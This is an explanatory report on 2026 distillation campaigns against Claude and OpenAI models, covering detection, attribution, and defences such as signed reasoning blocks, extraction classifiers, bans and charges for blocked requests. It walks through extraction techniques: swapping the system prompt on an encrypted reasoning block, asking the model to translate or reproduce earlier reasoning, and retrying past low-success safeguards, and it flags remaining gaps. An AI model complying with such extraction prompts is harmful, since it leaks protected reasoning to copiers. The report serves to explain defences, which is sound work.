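Anthropic detected the campaigns through repetition across accounts. It gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods, and their requests were synchronised.

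Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a company with high confidence, using internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Data that identifies individual employees would be strong evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The exchange counts are probably less certain than the identities of the companies, because when a network mixes one company's traffic with that of other customers, Anthropic has to judge which requests came from that company.

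### Later accusations

Anthropic's October post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), named a fourth company, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models while developing its GLM-5.3 model. A US government centre had assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

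Anthropic also said that some queries to Moonshot's Kimi models had reached Claude. It linked one of them, a request for an analysis of closed-circuit television surveillance, to China's People's Liberation Army. Khilar's analysis suggests that copying is hardest to detect when the copier disguises it by passing on customers' questions and keeping the replies.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an organised attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, with the earliest activity in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, as Panfilov and colleagues did in their experiments that month. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or gain access to stored conversations. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, by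 November OpenAI was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, and the pace had risen sharply over the summer. Google has joined Anthropic and OpenAI in arguing that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced abilities faster and more cheaply.

### Tying reasoning to its conversation and account

Anthropic's October defences mostly protect Claude's encrypted reasoning traces, which the company considers the most valuable material for anyone trying to copy the model. An attacker could take an encrypted block that Claude produced under the instruction "You are a coding agent", replace that instruction with one telling Claude to copy out its notes, and send the block back. Claude would then decrypt the reasoning and might print it.

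Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* explains how the API's new check prevents this. Each block carries a signature that depends on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and every earlier message. If any of these has changed, the API rejects the request. A customer can instead choose to have the API remove the affected block and all later ones, and Claude then answers without them. Each block also records the one before it, so a customer may delete blocks from the start of a conversation but not from the middle. Panfilov and colleagues had proposed a similar chain of fingerprints.

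Another check drops any block that the current model isn't allowed to read, which stops an attacker from passing a strong model's reasoning to a weaker one. The table shows how widely the other protections applied by December 2026, according to Anthropic's help article, also called *Preserved thinking*.

| Model | Earlier messages locked for accounts opened since 31 August | Locked for older accounts | Only the account that created a block, or a linked one, can read it |
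|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

The account rule covers a gap in the conversation check. An attacker who saved complete conversations before Anthropic banned him could send them from a new account, and they would pass the check because they were unaltered. With the account rule, the API drops the reasoning from them. The rule also protects people who publish records of their sessions without removing the encrypted blocks.

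Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. An attacker with an older account can still edit conversations on four of the six models, which probably makes older accounts more valuable to copiers. On every model, customers must be able to add a message to the end of a conversation, so an attacker can leave the existing conversation unchanged and ask the same model to write out its reasoning.

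### Screening for extraction attempts

Anthropic's second defence is a two-stage classifier that screens for such requests. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that the company has blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to reproduce it between tags. In October the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1, and Anthropic planned to add it to any later model strong enough to attract copiers. Teams inside and outside the company had tried to bypass it, and Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses they found.

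Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes an earlier two-stage filter for harmful requests. A small classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes whatever looks suspicious to a larger, more accurate one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because customers notice them only if the larger one confirms them. If the first stage flagged 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirmed 4% of those, the filter would block 0.08% of legitimate requests, and the larger classifier would have to check only about one request in 50.

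Anthropic says that the distillation filter's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, which means it wrongly blocks fewer than 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Even that rate may matter to customers who run coding agents, which can send 100 requests in one job. If the rate were 0.1% and errors were independent, nearly one in ten such jobs would run into at least one wrongful block. Errors are also unlikely to fall evenly across users. Requests from a teacher who asks Claude to explain how it reached an answer, or from a researcher who studies its reasoning, look more like extraction than a request for a recipe does.

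Even a filter with a low false-positive rate can block more legitimate requests than attacks if attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, and the filter catches 90% of attempts and wrongly blocks up to 0.1% of legitimate requests. In a million requests, it would block 900 attempts and up to 999 legitimate requests. If one request in 100 were an attempt, it would block 9,000 attempts and up to 990 legitimate requests.

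### Bans and charges

Anthropic's third defence targets attackers who keep trying. Anthropic links accounts that send similar prompts, pay in the same way or time their requests alike, and bans them together. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. It also limits how much some users can use Claude.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers. An attacker searching for a wording that gets through may need thousands of attempts, and now pays for the failed ones. Honest customers also pay when their requests are wrongly blocked. Anthropic applies the charge only where it estimates that the filter's error rate is below 0.1%, so the cost to a typical customer should be very small, but someone whose work regularly triggers the filter would pay more for unanswered requests.

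Anthropic says it has given up trillions of tokens of paid traffic by turning these networks away. The 16 million exchanges it reported in February would total only 160 billion tokens if they averaged 10,000 each. So either the exchanges were very long, or the networks carried far more traffic than the campaigns it described in February. Some of that traffic may have come from the proxy services' ordinary customers, who wanted to use Claude rather than copy it.

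### What developers had to change

People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications don't need to do anything. Developers who built software on the API may have to rewrite parts of it, because many programs edit earlier messages for innocent reasons. Some put the current time or the remaining budget into the system prompt with each request, which now invalidates all the reasoning in the conversation. Others add a reminder for one turn and delete it on the next, or link to a "latest screenshot" whose image keeps changing.

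Anthropic thinks the most common problem is software that condenses long conversations. A program that summarises the older messages and keeps the recent ones word for word now fails the check, because Claude produced the recent reasoning while the older messages were still in place. Developers can use Anthropic's own condensing tool, which was still in beta, or summarise the whole conversation and start afresh from the summary. Anthropic says starting afresh works about as well as more elaborate methods for most tasks.

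Letting the API drop the reasoning avoids the error but can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude writes. Someone who switches accounts mid-session has the same problem. Keeping a conversation unchanged does make it cheaper and faster to process, because the server can reuse its earlier work.

### How far extraction fell

Anthropic says that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", which is the basis for the 90% to 99% figure. In a one-line summary of its post, it claims more broadly to have reduced the rate of distillation by more than 90%. That doesn't follow from the drop in reasoning tokens, because distillers also train on ordinary answers. MiniMax's campaign, which made up most of the traffic reported in February, targeted coding and tool use, and much of that is visible in the answers.

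KultureGeek notes that Anthropic counted the tokens on its own platform and that no independent auditor has checked the count. Anthropic can only count extraction it detects, so its figures from before and after the new defences both omit any methods it hasn't discovered. For example, distillers might have been extracting 100 million tokens a day by methods Anthropic could detect and 20 million by one it couldn't. If the new defences cut the detected part to between 1 and 10 million and the attackers raised the undetected part to 30 million, Anthropic would report a fall of 90% to 99%. The real total would have fallen by about 70%, from 120 million to between 31 and 40 million.

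Copiers can also get Claude's output without using Anthropic's platform themselves. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have been buying logs of other people's conversations with AI models, held through legitimate accounts. These logs don't contain the hidden reasoning, but buyers can train on the answers or use trace inversion to write reasoning for them. Copiers might also switch to another provider's model, which would lower Anthropic's figure without changing the total amount of copying.

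It is still plausible that the kind of extraction Anthropic can see has fallen a lot, since Panfilov and colleagues could not repeat their attack after the providers tightened their checks. It is less clear how long the effect will last. Anthropic described its evidence as early, and it had been charging for blocked requests for only 18 days when it published the figures. It acknowledges that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attack on the new defences. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the company doesn't know how long they will hold up against new techniques.

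### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI has since introduced similar defences and measured them differently. For *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, OpenAI ran automated attackers against its own models and recorded how often the attackers recovered hidden reasoning.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
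| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, reports that the results combine six attacking models. It also reports that OpenAI added new safeguards by training the models to refuse extraction requests, filtering requests and answers, and tying reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer changes an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed. Older models can't read the new models' reasoning.

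Unlike Anthropic's count, a test like this includes attacks that would go unnoticed in real traffic. But it covers only attacks that the six models generated, and people may find others. A low success rate can also understate the risk when an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 0.9% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 36%. Fifty is the most attempts that Panfilov and colleagues made on one trace. Making that many would cost more than making one and be easier for OpenAI to notice.

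OpenAI also tested whether hiding the reasoning makes a copy worse. It trained students from the same starting model, some on what users can normally see (answers, reasoning summaries and tool use) and some on the exact reasoning traces as well. The students trained with the traces generally did better on tests of hacking ability, and they kept an advantage after further reinforcement learning when they could use plenty of computation for each answer. So the tokens that Anthropic counts are worth protecting. However, OpenAI did not compare the real traces with synthetic traces that an inversion model could write from the summaries.

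### Safety, fairness and the response of governments

Anthropic and OpenAI present distillation mainly as a danger to the public and secondarily as a loss to themselves. A copy can acquire a model's abilities without the safeguards that stop the original from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI argues that even harmless material can add to the danger, because a copy trained on ordinary coding help may learn skills that are also useful for breaking into systems.

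Wildeford adds a military argument in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. He cites an analysis of more than 9,000 procurement requests that China's armed forces issued in 2023 and 2024, which found that they wanted AI, including DeepSeek's models, for purposes such as surveillance and choosing targets. Another report he cites found DeepSeek's models in use in military and public security settings. These findings are good evidence that the Chinese military wants capable Chinese models, but they don't show how much of those models' ability came from Claude or GPT.

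That contribution is hard to estimate. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that it varies greatly by skill, and that a company with no training process of its own for a skill can improve very quickly by distilling the leading model. It also argues that most distillation is fairly benign and uses a model to clean up and refine data the company already has. Anthropic puts more weight on distillation. It says that these companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models, so people are wrong to treat that progress as proof that US export controls on advanced chips don't work. Anthropic has long supported those controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

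Critics object that the American companies built their own models from other people's work. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Tom's Hardware also cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Using Kimi differs from copying Claude in that Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so no one needs thousands of false accounts to use them. The dispute over books concerns copyright, whereas Anthropic's complaint concerns fraud and broken terms of service. The objection still weakens the claim that copying Claude is uniquely unfair, but it has little bearing on the safety argument, since a copy without safeguards is as dangerous whether or not the original's owner behaved well.

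China has rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI. According to KultureGeek, the US government has itself accused Moonshot of taking abilities from an Anthropic model for Kimi K3. The American companies have taken their concerns to the government and want its help preventing distillation. They also share technical details of the attacks, so that when one company discovers a network of accounts, the others can find it more easily.

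RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) supports the case for government involvement. It argues that technical measures probably won't change the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse, and that broader policy tools might be needed. A company that is behind and can't buy enough advanced chips may still find a costly, imperfect copy cheaper than developing the same abilities itself.
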